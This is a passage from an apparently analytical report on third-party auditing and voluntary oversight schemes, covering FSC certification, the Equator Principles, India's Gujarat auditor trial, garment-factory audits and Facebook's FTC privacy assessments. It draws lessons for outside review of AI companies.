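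Earthsight also points out that after the FSC suspended certification in Russia and Belarus in 2022, the area of certified forest fell by about 30%, yet the number of companies licensed to handle FSC wood rose by about 37%. This might mean that Russian timber is entering the system under false labels. The FSC attributed the increase to market demand, according to Mongabay's *FSC to vote on new traceability rules amid fraud allegations* (2025). That is also possible, because a company can hold a chain-of-custody certificate without handling any certified wood.

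### Schweighofer and La Oroza

The FSC refuses to work with companies that trade in illegal wood, even in uncertified parts of their business. But its auditors don't check those parts, so the FSC relies on outsiders to notice and complain. Corey Brinkema, the president of its American branch, told Mongabay that no one would get certified if auditors had to examine every part of every company.

The Environmental Investigation Agency, a nonprofit, linked the large Austrian timber company Holzindustrie Schweighofer to illegal logging in Romania, and WWF filed a complaint with the FSC in November 2015. The FSC appointed an independent panel in 2016, and the panel concluded that Schweighofer was involved in the illegal timber trade, according to Scoop's *FSC disassociates from Schweighofer, following WWF complaint*. The investigators reported that the company had repeatedly taken wood from a 794-hectare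 plot in Retezat National Park, according to Eco-Business' *FSC puts timber processor on probation after ‘scathing’ investigation*. Schweighofer had bought the plot in 2008, but prosecutors argued that the sellers had obtained it illegally.

The FSC first put Schweighofer on probation. WWF kept pressing it to investigate illegal wood and false measurements of incoming timber, and new allegations emerged. In February 2017, 15 months after the complaint, the FSC cut its ties with the company. This was the most severe penalty it could impose, and Schweighofer was one of the biggest firms in the European industry. But two outside organisations had to expose the problem, and WWF had to keep pushing even after the panel had reported.

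Governments acted first in the case of the Peruvian company Inversiones La Oroza. In September 2015, a ship delivered 71 containers of rainforest timber to Houston. By early December, US customs officials had blocked the shipment because loggers had cut the wood illegally and exporters had used fraudulent permits. Peruvian police seized more timber in the Amazon port of Iquitos. Mongabay, citing the Peruvian newspaper *La República*, reported that the Houston shipment and much of the wood seized in Peru came from La Oroza.

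La Oroza also sold wood under the FSC's Controlled Wood label, which covers uncertified wood that has passed much lighter checks and that companies may mix with certified wood. The Rainforest Alliance's certification arm had certified some of La Oroza's operations. When Mongabay asked Brinkema about the company, he said he hadn't heard of the case. Mongabay's article, which it corrected on 22 January 2016, mentions no action by the FSC against La Oroza.

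In the FSC's defence, it had never vouched for the wood in Houston. Mongabay corrected its story, which had wrongly stated that the shipment would have carried the FSC logo. But this defence also shows how little a buyer can learn from a certificate about the parts of a company it doesn't cover. An AI developer could cause the same confusion if outsiders reviewed the model it sells but not a more powerful one it uses internally.

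### Reforms up to 2026

The complaints process had its own conflicts of interest. In 2020 Grant Rosoman of Greenpeace International, which had quit the scheme two years earlier, called on the FSC to publish the conflicts of board members involved in investigations, according to Eco-Business' *Pressure on FSC to address transparency and conflict of interest concerns*. Kim Carstensen, then the FSC's director general, denied that conflicts had ever affected a board decision. Board members with a conflict had to declare it and stay out of the discussion. But Carstensen admitted that the three-member complaints panels were a "weakness", because almost everyone who knew enough about a giant Indonesian paper company had some connection to it. One option was to hire outside investigators.

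Some FSC rules now deal with this directly. Companies it has expelled can go through a remedy process to repair the damage they did. The outside experts who work on the process must declare that they are not under the company's authority or influence, and report any conflict of interest that arises later, according to a January summary by the FSC (2026).

The FSC has made less progress on the risks of having companies pay the certification bodies that audit them. Simon Counsell, one of its founders, left because he thought this arrangement caused a "race to the bottom", in which the most lenient certifier gets the most business. The Rainforest Alliance, then a certifier, argued in FSC's *Can CBs deliver independent audits?* that certifiers can compete on quality and that auditors who know a company well work more efficiently. In 2017 FSC members voted to investigate threats to the system's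 integrity. The resulting report acknowledged the risk from client payment and recommended more research, according to Earthsight. The FSC discussed it in 2021, worried about higher costs and poor uptake, and left the matter unresolved. In 2025 it consulted on new rules for certification bodies, including an annex on avoiding conflicts of interest (FSC, *Public consultation on the general requirements for certification bodies and related procedures*, 2025).

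Transparency has also improved slowly. In 2020 the FSC did not publish maps of its certified forests, and Rosoman said that companies had blocked this. Missing records make it harder to test whether certification works. Miteva and colleagues left out two certified concessions because they had no reliable boundary data for them, and Blackman and colleagues had to drop 37 of 101 Mexican forests because they couldn't match them to land records or find the certificates' dates. In 2022 members also voted for formal rules on the FSC's relationship with ASI, partly to make that relationship more transparent. The FSC began drafting the rules in December 2025.

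At the General Assembly in October 2025, members considered motions to strengthen the oversight of auditors and improve the handling of complaints. FSC's *Motions Outcomes* (2025) lists both by title. Neither is among the 16 successful motions FSC (2025) named afterwards, though that list may be incomplete.

The biggest change is in traceability. The FSC had already stepped up checks on particular products. Lesprom's *FSC defends integrity amid criticism, cites blockchain tracing and 2024 Eurasia probe* reports that it blocked four companies over false claims about birch plywood. PAP News' *New investigation into certified takeaway food container supply chains* reports that ASI was due to examine takeaway food containers through 2026. The FSC was also introducing FSC Trace, a digital system for following wood through the supply chain, but planned to make it compulsory only where it considered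 the risk high.

In 2025 the retailer Kingfisher and WWF proposed volume tracking for every certified company. They stated in their motion that the FSC's existing controls could not prevent false claims. The motion passed this time, so the economic chamber must have supported it. The FSC's published wording (2025) cautiously commits it to "gradually phase in" the requirement. Jason Grant, who leads WWF's work on the FSC, had warned that forcing it on companies too quickly could break the system. According to Wood Central, the draft before the vote called for a study first and left the final decision to the next General Assembly in 2028, six years after the economic chamber's veto.

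## Can the Equator Principles work without outside review of the banks?

The Equator Principles require an independent consultant to examine the riskiest mines, dams and pipelines that banks finance, but they don't require any outside review of the banks themselves. Each bank grades its own projects, decides whether its borrowers have done enough, and reports on itself once a year. The best evidence that this arrangement changes anything comes from four big American banks that all left the scheme in 2024.

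### From the loan application to the contract

Suppose a company wants to borrow $400 million to build a copper mine in Zambia. The Equator Principles apply to project finance for projects that cost at least $10 million. In project finance, the lender is repaid from the project's own income. The principles also cover some large corporate loans that mainly pay for a single project.

The bank first puts the mine in a risk category. Category A means significant harm that may be irreversible, B means limited and mostly reversible harm, and C means little or none. A mine that displaces a village would be in category A. The company must then assess the mine's effects on people and the environment against the standards of the International Finance Corporation, the World Bank's arm for lending to private companies. It must also consult the people affected, set up a grievance mechanism, and write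 an action plan for anything that falls short of those standards.

An independent consultant reviews this work for every category A project and, "as appropriate", for category B projects, according to Open Risk Manual's *Equator Principle 7*. The consultant must be independent of the borrower but works for the lenders. The phrase "as appropriate" gives banks a lot of discretion. In Bank of Africa's *Equator Principles Annual Report 2025* (2026), consultants reviewed all three category A projects but none of the ten category B projects financed in the same way. So whether an outsider reviews a project depends largely on how the bank grades it.

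Finally, the bank writes the company's duties into the loan contract as covenants, or binding promises. The mining company might promise to follow the action plan and send regular reports. For the most sensitive projects, the consultant keeps monitoring through construction and operation, according to BNP Paribas' *Equator Principles Implementation Report 2025*. If the company breaks a covenant, the bank can demand a remedy and may ultimately be able to call in the loan, whereas the Global Network Initiative has no comparable power over its members.

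The Principles are less definite about when a bank should refuse to lend. A bank is not supposed to finance a client that won't or can't comply. But the rules govern how a bank assesses a project and set no level of damage at which it must refuse, as Weber and Acheta (2016) point out in *The Equator Principles*, a working paper for a United Nations inquiry into sustainable finance. Under the scheme's guidance on competition law, banks should also consider that any client can comply, given "sufficient willingness and time".

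### How a bank reports on itself

Each year a bank must publish the number of deals it closed, broken down by risk category, sector and region, and state whether a consultant reviewed them. It must also describe how it applies the Principles. It names a project only if the client agrees, and it can leave out commercially sensitive information.

Nobody checks these reports for accuracy. The scheme's secretariat confirms that a report contains the required items, but does not verify the data or how a bank applies the Principles, according to the Equator Principles' *Signatories & EPFI Reporting*. The secretariat would struggle to verify either. It has the equivalent of 2.5 full-time staff for 126 signatories, and each bank pays £7,500 a year, according to the Equator Principles' *Our Strategy*. That comes to about £945,000 if every bank pays in full, which would pay for few thorough examinations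 of international banks.

Bank of Africa's report has an error that a checker would probably have caught. It lists a category C project among the project finance deals whose clients agreed to be named, but the same table records no category C project finance. The error is trivial in itself, but a reader cannot tell whether the more important figures are any more accurate.

Full signatories must also undergo an "Independent Review" of their own procedures at least every three years and publish a summary. The reviewer can be a department of the bank, so the review need not be an outside check. Commonwealth Bank of Australia used its internal auditors, who looked at a sample of the year's deals, according to the Equator Principles' *Commonwealth Bank of Australia (2025)*. The published summary lists "opportunities to strengthen" the bank's procedures, including clearer roles and better training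 and monitoring, but includes no finding on whether any of the sampled loans broke the rules. Anthropic's review of its own first year was also internal, but it did list four specific shortfalls.

Bank of Africa relied on a periodic outside assessment of its general management system, which includes its environmental procedures. The bank itself then concluded that it had "appropriately embedded" the Principles. It said it might get more specific assurance in future.

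A bank has been able to stay on the list without anyone confirming that it follows the Principles. When the members introduced rules for removing banks in 2010, they allowed removal only for failing to report or failing to pay the fee, according to BankTrack, a campaign group that monitors banks. In 2020 BankTrack was still asking them to remove banks that persistently broke the Principles.

### What BankTrack could and couldn't find

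BankTrack tried to test compliance from outside. In August 2020 it published a study of 37 projects in high-risk sectors such as oil, mining and hydropower. It looked for evidence that each project had a grievance mechanism and a process for consulting affected people, and put its initial findings to the banks. For 24 projects (65%), it could not find evidence of one or both, including 16 (43% of the total) for which it found evidence of neither.

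Several banks replied that the processes existed but that they could not provide evidence, in some cases because of client confidentiality. They may have been right, since a missing web page doesn't prove a breach. A mining company might have held ten village meetings and posted a local-language notice about complaints without publishing any of it online. BankTrack's figures also can't be generalized to all Equator projects, because BankTrack wants banks to stop financing fossil fuels and picked sectors where it expected trouble.

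Still, confidentiality is a strange reason for a bank to withhold information about a grievance mechanism, because the Principles require the borrower to tell affected communities that it exists. A bank may have good reasons to keep the interest rate secret, but it's hard to see how revealing where villagers can complain would harm its client.

The second study, BankTrack's *Equator Banks fail communities on consultation and grievance mechanisms, new study finds* (November 2020), relied more on the people affected. It covered nine projects financed since 2016 and found that in seven of them, affected people had not received adequate assessment documents. At the Nachtigal hydropower project in Cameroon, the company had set up a grievance mechanism, but local communities didn't know about it. They also described consultation meetings as threatening and said people felt unable to raise concerns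 there. Nine projects are too few to estimate how common this is, but a bank that only checked whether Nachtigal had a grievance mechanism would have missed the problem.

These communities can't take a complaint to the scheme itself. In 2019, 79 civil society groups and their partners called for a central complaints body, and the association promised to consider one. The association's chair later said the body would not be created, according to BankTrack's *Tracking the Equator Principles* (2025).

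### Did the banks change?

BankTrack's studies can't show whether the Principles improve projects, because they don't compare Equator projects with others. A project with poor consultation might have had none at all under a different lender. Self-selection is also a problem, as with certified forests, because the banks that joined may already have been more careful.

Weber and Acheta found signs of this when they interviewed representatives of six member banks and one NGO in 2014. The bankers valued the Principles for protecting their reputation and managing risk, but none said that adoption had changed how their bank assessed projects. Weber and Acheta concluded that the banks were already following similar guidelines, and that the Principles mostly made existing practice more visible.

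Weber and Acheta checked the reports of all 80 Equator Principles members against seven requirements taken from the scheme's guidelines. Only two banks met all seven, though 85% met at least four. Few banks presented their figures in a way that let readers work out, for example, how many high-risk mines they had financed in Africa.

Six interviews are weak evidence that nothing changed. A banker in 2014 might not remember how colleagues assessed dams in 2002, or might prefer to say that the bank had always been responsible. Interviews with members also can't show what happened at banks that never joined.

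O'Sullivan and O'Dwyer, in *The structuration of issue-based fields*, followed the scheme's development from 2003 to 2008 and took a more favourable view. They describe how environmental and social risk became part of the credit analysis for project finance, and how banks began to report on it. They give much of the credit to NGOs, which campaigned for change in an industry that had shown little interest in the subject. They also found that the banks partly captured the issue, because they had the resources to design rules that suited them. The study can't separate the effect of the Principles from that of the campaigns.

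### Four banks and 17,643 loans

*The Economic Consequences of Firms’ Commitment to ESG Practices*, by Amiram, Gavious and colleagues, is the most ambitious attempt to measure the effect of the Principles. They studied Citi, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and JPMorgan, which adopted the Principles at different times between June 2003 and December 2006. This let them compare each bank's loans before and after adoption with similar loans from banks that had not yet joined or never did.

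Suppose the share of Citi's contracts with an environmental covenant rose from 50% to 75%, while the share at the other banks rose from 50% to 56%. The estimated effect would be 25 − 6 = 19 percentage points. Comparing the changes removes any fixed difference between the banks, such as Citi always having been more cautious, and any trend they all share.

The sample contained 17,643 loans made between 2001 and 2007, though Amiram and colleagues could get usable contracts for only 1,340. They found large changes:

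| | Sample average | Estimated change after adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Interest margin | 2.13 points | −0.44 points |
| Contracts with an environmental covenant | 61.5% | +19 points |
| Length of environmental covenants | 256 words | +164 words |
| Contracts requiring an environmental audit or outside advice | 16.1% | +14 points |

One borrower, NCI Building Systems, had only limited environmental terms in its contract with Bank of America before the bank joined the Equator Principles. Its later contract required it to disclose environmental problems and act on them.

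Borrowers' emissions scores also improved, by about 8 points on a 100-point scale in the year after the loan. After adoption, an environmental covenant was associated with a 39-point increase in the chance that the loan was renegotiated within three years and a 24-point increase in the chance that it ended early. Amiram and colleagues interpret this as evidence that banks enforced the covenants. They may be right, but their data don't include the reasons loans were renegotiated or ended, so a case where a bank released a polluter from its covenant would also be recorded as a renegotiation.

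The study also measured a side effect of the Principles. The loans were mostly ordinary business loans, which the Principles did not cover at the time, and the theory is that banks applied to them what they had learned from project finance. So the study can't show whether the people around a dam in Cameroon were any better off.

Self-selection among borrowers remains a problem, since cleaner companies may have preferred Equator banks. Amiram and colleagues tested for this by comparing loans to the same company. In that test, the interest margin fell by 0.20 points instead of 0.44, and the fall was statistically significant only at the loose 10% level. When they limited the sample to companies that had borrowed from the same bank before and after it joined, the fall was 0.35 points. They report these tests for interest rates but not for covenants or emissions, so emissions may have improved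 partly because different companies borrowed.

The banks also chose when to join. Citi helped to draft the Principles while the Rainforest Action Network, an environmental group, was campaigning against it. A bank in that position might have tightened its contracts anyway, so the study can't separate the effect of the Principles from that of the campaign that led to them. Still, the longer covenants are hard to dismiss as superficial, because they are in contracts that borrowers had to sign. The study is reasonable evidence of a real change at these four banks in the 2000s, with no outside body checking them.

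### The same four banks leave

By 5 March 2024, JPMorgan, Citi, Wells Fargo and Bank of America were no longer listed as signatories to the Equator Principles. *JPMorgan, Citi, Wells, BoA are no longer signatories to the Equator Principles* (Jessop, Binnie and Kerber, 2024) reported that each bank said the Principles would continue to inform its decisions. Citi and Wells Fargo cited a restructuring of the scheme. JPMorgan said it had enough expertise of its own and was "never bound by third-party dictates". Bank of America stressed its ability to make independent decisions about risk.

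The restructuring did take place. On 1 January 2024, a new legal structure replaced the old association, and members had to become signatories under it. The Dutch development bank FMO (2024) also left at that point, calling it a logical moment to reconsider. FMO said that European law increasingly covered the same issues and that it would keep applying the International Finance Corporation's standards to its riskier deals.

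Politics probably mattered too. Republican politicians had been suggesting that belonging to such groups could break competition law. None of the four banks gave this as its reason, but JPMorgan and Bank of America emphasized their independence, as one would expect of banks worried about accusations of collusion. ESG Dive reported that the same four later left the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, a climate group.

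The number of Equator Principles signatories fell from about 140 at the start of 2024 to 126 in June 2026, as departures, mergers and removals outnumbered new members. But the scheme did not collapse. At least three banks joined in 2024, including Colombia's Banco de Bogotá, and Germany's Commerzbank published its first report for 2025.

Richard Brooks of the environmental group Stand.earth accused the American banks of abandoning "a bare minimum set of standards which banks themselves have set". The banks may be lending as they did before, but they no longer have to report to the scheme each year, so outsiders have also lost the limited evidence they had.

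The banks that left the Equator Principles lost very little by leaving. They needed nobody's permission, and they could still describe their policies as consistent with the Principles. This limits what the scheme can require of the remaining members. If it required a tough outside review, a bank that objected could leave and still say much the same things about itself. AI companies can avoid such a requirement even more easily, because they can revise their own frameworks without leaving anything.

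### Do the covenants survive?

The covenants in existing loans should survive a bank's exit from the Equator Principles. If the Zambian mining company signed its contract in 2022, it made its promises to the lender, whether or not the lender is still a member. Those promises normally last until the company repays the loan or the parties change the terms. Revising the Principles doesn't cancel old duties either, and the scheme still applies its 2013 version to deals that banks took on under it.

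A commitment in a loan contract has an advantage over a public pledge, but it binds the borrower rather than the bank. The lender can waive a breach, and villagers near a mine normally have no right to enforce a contract they never signed. Binding agreements in the garment industry, by contrast, have given unions a way to enforce brands' promises.

A bank also has reasons not to enforce the covenants. In project finance, the mine's income repays the loan, so a bank that shuts the mine down over pollution cuts off its own repayments. Weber and Acheta raise this problem and doubt that banks could easily close a project for repeated violations. Smaller threats, such as holding back the next instalment until the company has rehoused a village, are more believable, but they work best before the bank has paid out the whole loan.

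Several banks usually lend jointly to a large project. This offers some protection if one of them leaves the scheme, because the others may still be signatories and may object to waiving the promises in the loan contract. Future projects have less protection, because a bank that has left can choose which promises to put in new contracts.

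## Does it matter who chooses and pays the assessor?

Assessors may lose the next contract if they report a fault, and they usually keep the client if they miss it. This can weaken a review without anyone lying, because an assessor can take fewer samples or accept a manager's explanation too quickly. Compliance Week's *The auditor's role in supply chain due diligence* describes factory auditors who had missed child labour and spoke of pressure from those who arranged and paid for the audits to produce light-touch findings.

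Other incentives encourage assessors to be strict. A lenient assessor's approval does little to help a company convince sceptics, and a scheme or regulator can remove a bad assessor from its list. Members of the Global Network Initiative and forest managers seeking FSC certification choose and pay their own assessors, while the Fair Labor Association's staff assign them. The best evidence on whether these arrangements matter comes from polluting factories in India, where false reports fell by about 80% after auditors stopped depending on the plants they audited.

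### The Gujarat trial

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, ordered highly polluting plants to commission a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured the pollution, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the board could strike off auditors who filed false reports. Officials still suspected that some auditors were holding back, but had "no proof", as one later told the HKS Case Program (2016). Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements.

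Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the board to test an alternative, which they describe in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Their two-year trial covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly assigned 233 plants to a new system and left the other 240 in the old one.

In the new system, the researchers randomly assigned each plant an auditor, whom the plant had to accept. They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days after the audit. In the second year, the researchers tied pay to how closely the auditors' readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the least accurate quarter 35,000, and the rest 40,000.

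Near the end of the trial, the colleges also re-measured pollution at a sample of plants in the old system, where auditors had no warning that anyone might check. The researchers could then compare what auditors reported with what the colleges found:

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the legal limit, according to the colleges | 56% | 62% |
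| False reports of compliance (the difference) | 29 points | 5 points |

The new system cut false reports of compliance by 81%. In the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), while the colleges found that 59% did. 73% of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, at between 75% and 100% of it, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. Auditors who invented readings had reason to choose that range, since a plant that narrowly complies attracts less attention than one that reports almost no pollution.

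Some firms worked in both systems at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new terms. Better auditors joining the new system therefore can't explain the improvement.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by J-PAL, the research network behind the trial, reports a 28% cut for air and water combined, which is easier to grasp but doesn't show that difference. The average also depends on a few extremely dirty plants in the old system. When the researchers capped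 the highest 1% of readings, the estimated fall shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the worst polluters made nearly all the cuts in pollution. They had the most to fear from an honest report, since the board punished extreme violations far more often than small ones. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the board threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in over 70% of cases. For plants less than 50% over the limit, it did so in under 10%.

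### Which part of the package worked?

The trial changed who chose the auditor, who paid, how much they paid, and whether anyone checked the auditor's work. Every plant in the new system got all four changes, so the results can't show how much each one contributed.

Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform depend on one another. If a central fund pays the auditor but the plant still chooses, the plant can shop for a lenient one. A plant that can't choose its auditor may still bribe the one it gets, unless someone might re-measure the pollution. If re-measurement is the only change, auditors still have a reason to please the plants that hire them.

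The trial offers some evidence on individual parts of the package. Pollution readings in the new system's audit reports jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the bonus for accuracy began. Audit firms whose work the colleges had recently re-measured also became more accurate at plants in the old system, perhaps because they realised that someone might check there too. Neither finding comes from a randomised comparison, so both are tentative, and both concern checking and rewarding accuracy rather than who pays. The trial is very good evidence that an auditor's terms of work matter, but much weaker evidence that a central fund would achieve a lot by itself.

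Gujarat later adopted only part of the model tested in the trial. *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), published by 3ie, which supported the trial, reports that the board introduced random assignment and fixed fees in January 2015. By 2019 the board still hadn't introduced on-site re-checks, and its officials were reviewing the audit reports themselves. Nobody seems to have measured whether this reduced version works, or to have repeated the trial elsewhere. Two other Indian states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, studied the model but made no changes.

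India has since adopted part of it nationally. The Environment Audit Rules of August 2025 provide for random assignment of auditors, a ban on conflicts of interest, and penalties including debarment, according to TaxTMI, an Indian legal information site. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* warns that gaps in transparency and unclear authority could undermine the auditors' credibility.

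### 16,795 factory audits

Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, studied the same problem in factories that supply international brands. They obtained one of the world's largest auditing companies' records of 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. The auditors reported an average of 6.5 violations per audit, on matters such as child labour, working hours and safety.

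Short and colleagues compared different audits of the same factory, so a factory that was always dangerous couldn't distort the results. They found these differences:

| Feature of the audit | Difference in violations reported |
|---|---|
| The supplier or an agent paid, rather than the brand | −0.6 |
| At least one auditor had audited the factory before | −0.3 |
| All-female team, compared with all-male | +0.35 |
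| Mixed team, compared with all-male | nearly +0.5 |
| Each extra training course taken by the best-trained auditor | +0.14 |

The difference associated with who pays is about 8%, as large as that associated with four training courses. More experienced teams also reported more violations, though the increase shrank with each extra year. Neither graduate degrees nor unannounced visits made a detectable difference.

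This is weaker evidence of cause than the Gujarat trial. Nobody decided at random who would pay, and nobody went back to count the violations that auditors had missed. For example, a brand might start asking a supplier to pay for its own audits once conditions there had improved, and the auditors would then report fewer violations because there were fewer. Interviews suggested that brands didn't decide this way, but Short and colleagues acknowledge that an unmeasured factor could still explain their results.

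Their 8% also shouldn't be compared with Gujarat's 81%, because the study compares two kinds of client that both have an interest in the result, whereas in Gujarat a fund with no stake in a clean report paid the auditors. A brand that pays for an audit is a customer too, and it may not welcome bad news about a cheap and reliable supplier.

### Ali Enterprises

On 11 September 2012, a fire at the Ali Enterprises clothing factory in Karachi killed more than 250 people. The windows had bars and only one exit was open, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Inspectors Certified Pakistani Factory as Safe Before Disaster*. Two inspectors had visited the factory, and three weeks before the fire the Italian firm RINA certified it under SA8000, a labour standard run by the New York nonprofit Social Accountability International.

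SA8000 covers health and safety, and the inspectors went to the factory, so the problem was neither the audit's scope nor access to the building. RINA maintains that the factory complied when RINA audited it, about two months before the fire, and that photographs taken afterwards show substantially different conditions. The inspectors may well have found the doors open, since a manager can lock an exit in seconds, but bars on windows are harder to explain as a late change.

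Who paid RINA may explain why its audit missed serious dangers. Short and colleagues note that factories sometimes seek and pay for SA8000 audits themselves, so RINA may have depended on the factory for business. But the German retailer KiK, the factory's main buyer, had arranged its own audits. According to KiK's *Factory Fire in Karachi* (2014), an independent firm audited the factory four times, most recently in December 2011, until "no fire safety findings were left". If those auditors also missed serious dangers, having the buyer commission the audits did not prevent the same failure.

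The inspections themselves were therefore most likely at fault, either because the inspectors lacked skill or care or because the owners deceived them. Commercial pressure could explain a lack of care, but no public evidence shows that it did. In 2020 a Pakistani court treated the fire as arson and sentenced two men to death, according to Clean Clothes Campaign's *Verdict Ali Enterprise factory fire ignores systemic safety failures*. Arson would explain how the fire started, but not why so many workers couldn't get out.

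The certificate may also have done harm. The campaign group argues that it left the owners and KiK with no incentive to make the factory safer. After the fire, the owners' lawyer used the certificate in their defence, according to a New York Times investigation preserved by News Sniffer.

### PwC and Facebook

A 2012 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator, required Facebook to have an outside assessor examine its privacy programme every two years. The accounting firm PwC carried out the assessments. PwC's 2017 report found that Facebook's privacy controls were working with "sufficient effectiveness", according to EPIC (2018), a privacy group that obtained a redacted copy. By then the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had harvested the data of 87 million users.

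The scope of the assessments was a large part of the problem. Gray (2018), in *Understanding and Improving Privacy “Audits” under FTC Orders*, found that Facebook's management had written the criteria for the assessment and that PwC relied on management's assertions. Gray quotes a security expert's example in which an assessor may confirm that a company has a policy requiring strong passwords, while a proper audit would try to set a weak one. MLex's *FTC-mandated privacy assessments fall short of expectations* reports that Facebook also changed the standard between assessments.

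PwC may also have lacked access to relevant information. Facebook already knew about the misuse of data when PwC gave its favourable verdict, but it is unclear whether Facebook told PwC, according to Wccftech's *FTC and PwC’s 2017 Privacy Audit of Facebook Failed*. An assessor who relies on management for information is unlikely to discover what it leaves out.

Payment alone can't explain PwC's 2017 conclusion, because the firm reached the opposite one two years later while still working as Facebook's assessor. In June 2019, PwC reported that it had been unable to finish its investigation but would otherwise have found the controls ineffective, according to The Hill's *Latest audit faulted Facebook for failing to protect user privacy*. By then, the FTC had reopened its case and Congress had questioned Mark Zuckerberg. PwC knew much more about where to look, and another clean report could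 have badly damaged its reputation.

In July 2019 the FTC fined Facebook $5 billion and tightened the rules for its assessor. According to the FTC (2019), the assessor now had to gather facts, sample and test for itself, and could not rely primarily on what management told it. Facebook still selected the assessor, as JD Supra points out, but the FTC had to approve the choice. Only the FTC and an independent committee of Facebook's board could remove the assessor.

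In July 2021 Protiviti, a consulting firm hired by Facebook (now Meta), reported "gaps and weaknesses" in the company's privacy programme, according to Insurance Journal (2023). The FTC cited these findings in 2023 when it accused Meta of breaking the new order. So an assessor hired by a company can produce a report that hurts it, at least when a regulator protects the assessor's position and demands real testing. But the FTC changed several things at once, right after a record fine, so we can't tell which change mattered most in this case either. The public also learned little about the weaknesses, because Facebook and the FTC redacted the details, according to MLex's *Facebook's comprehensive privacy improvements after US FTC order had gaps and weaknesses*.

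### Ways to make assessors less dependent

Rotating audit firms is a common proposal, but probably the weakest if used alone. Gujarat already limited firms to three years at a plant, and its auditors still filed false reports on a huge scale. A firm that must leave one client needs to find another, so it still benefits from a reputation for leniency. Short and colleagues' results give some support for rotating the individuals who visit, but the difference was only 0.3 violations per audit.

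A central fund stops the company from rewarding a friendly assessor and lets the scheme set a fee that covers the work, which in Gujarat meant nearly doubling it. However, a voluntary scheme's fund depends on money from members who can leave. The Fair Labor Association made its assessors independent of any one brand, but Anner pointed out that the association itself relied on brands for much of its income.

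If the scheme assigns assessors, companies can't shop around for them. The Gujarat researchers could assign auditors at random because dozens of firms could do the job, and 42 worked in the trial's first year. Far fewer people can judge whether the safeguards on a frontier AI model work, and the company may know best who they are. The results on training suggest that competence matters a great deal, and an independent assessor who doesn't understand the evidence is not much use. Duflo and colleagues accept that appointments of more than a year may be better when an assessor needs a long time to learn a client's business. A scheme could make such appointments itself and let the company object to a particular assessor on security grounds, but not choose the replacement.

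Re-checks can catch incompetence as well as bias, so they are especially valuable after a case like Ali Enterprises. The FSC's accreditation body already checks certification bodies' work. Repeating a review of a six-month-old executive decision is harder than taking another pollution reading, but a second assessor could examine the same records or re-run a sample of the tests. Re-checks are also easy to drop. 3ie suggests that a shortage of money or staff, or the influence of existing auditors, may explain why Gujarat had not introduced them.

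Another approach is to make assessors liable for the harm that follows a careless report. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *NGO coalition files OECD complaint with Italian NCP against auditor RINA* (2018) describes a complaint that eight organisations filed six years after the Karachi fire, alleging that RINA and its subcontractor had failed to detect the dangers. The complaint went to an Italian government office that handles complaints under international guidelines for businesses but can't order compensation. The threat of paying damages would give assessors a much stronger reason to be careful, though it wouldn't address mistakes that nobody discovers. It could also drive good firms out of the market, or lead them to add so many caveats that their reports become unusable.

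Duflo and colleagues estimate that the Gujarat reforms cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of $7,300, though they call these figures far from definitive. No one can make a similar estimate for reviews of AI companies yet, but an assessor's fee would be tiny compared with the cost of training a frontier model. The companies would probably worry more about delays and leaks.

Companies can also argue that their staff will speak more openly to an assessor they know and trust. That is plausible where the evidence is secret and mostly unwritten. But in factories, returning auditors reported fewer violations, so any gain in openness didn't produce more findings. The FTC's 2019 order requires Facebook to give its assessor "all relevant privacy information" and forbids it to mislead the assessor, so disclosure doesn't depend on trust. The FTC can take Facebook to court if it disobeys,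 a power that none of the four voluntary schemes has over its members.

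## Do seats for civil society prevent capture?

Who runs a scheme matters when the scheme, rather than the companies, chooses the assessors. Outsiders hold at least half the votes at the Global Network Initiative, the Fair Labor Association and the Forest Stewardship Council. Those votes can stop companies from weakening a rule or clearing each other. But they don't give outsiders information, staff or money, and they can't stop a company from leaving.

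### What a vote can stop

Votes at the Forest Stewardship Council have shown that a veto mostly protects a scheme's existing rules, whichever side uses it. The NGOs' veto is therefore valuable in a scheme that started with tough rules, but if the rules started weak, companies can block stronger ones just by voting no. MSI Integrity's *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020), a critique of these schemes, makes a similar argument and adds that few of them began with strong monitoring or penalties.

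Outsiders don't always resist a weaker standard, though. The Global Network Initiative dropped the word "compliance" from its principles in 2015 even though NGOs sat on its board, perhaps because the NGOs also wanted the telecoms companies to join.

Reform can stall even when everyone agrees on the problem. Members of the Ethical Trading Initiative, which brings together brands, unions and NGOs, acknowledged that brands' purchasing practices and weak trade unions were central to poor working conditions. But an evaluation the initiative commissioned found that it still hadn't dealt with either adequately. According to MSI Integrity, the evaluators called the initiative's three-sided membership "at once its greatest strength and its key weakness".

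### What a seat doesn't provide

In the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI), governments and oil, gas and mining companies disclose the payments between them. MSI Integrity observed nine meetings of the EITI's board between 2015 and 2018 and concluded that the NGOs were at a serious disadvantage, even though the EITI should be a favourable case for them. Foundations and the World Bank support their participation, and a network of more than 700 groups helps to coordinate it.

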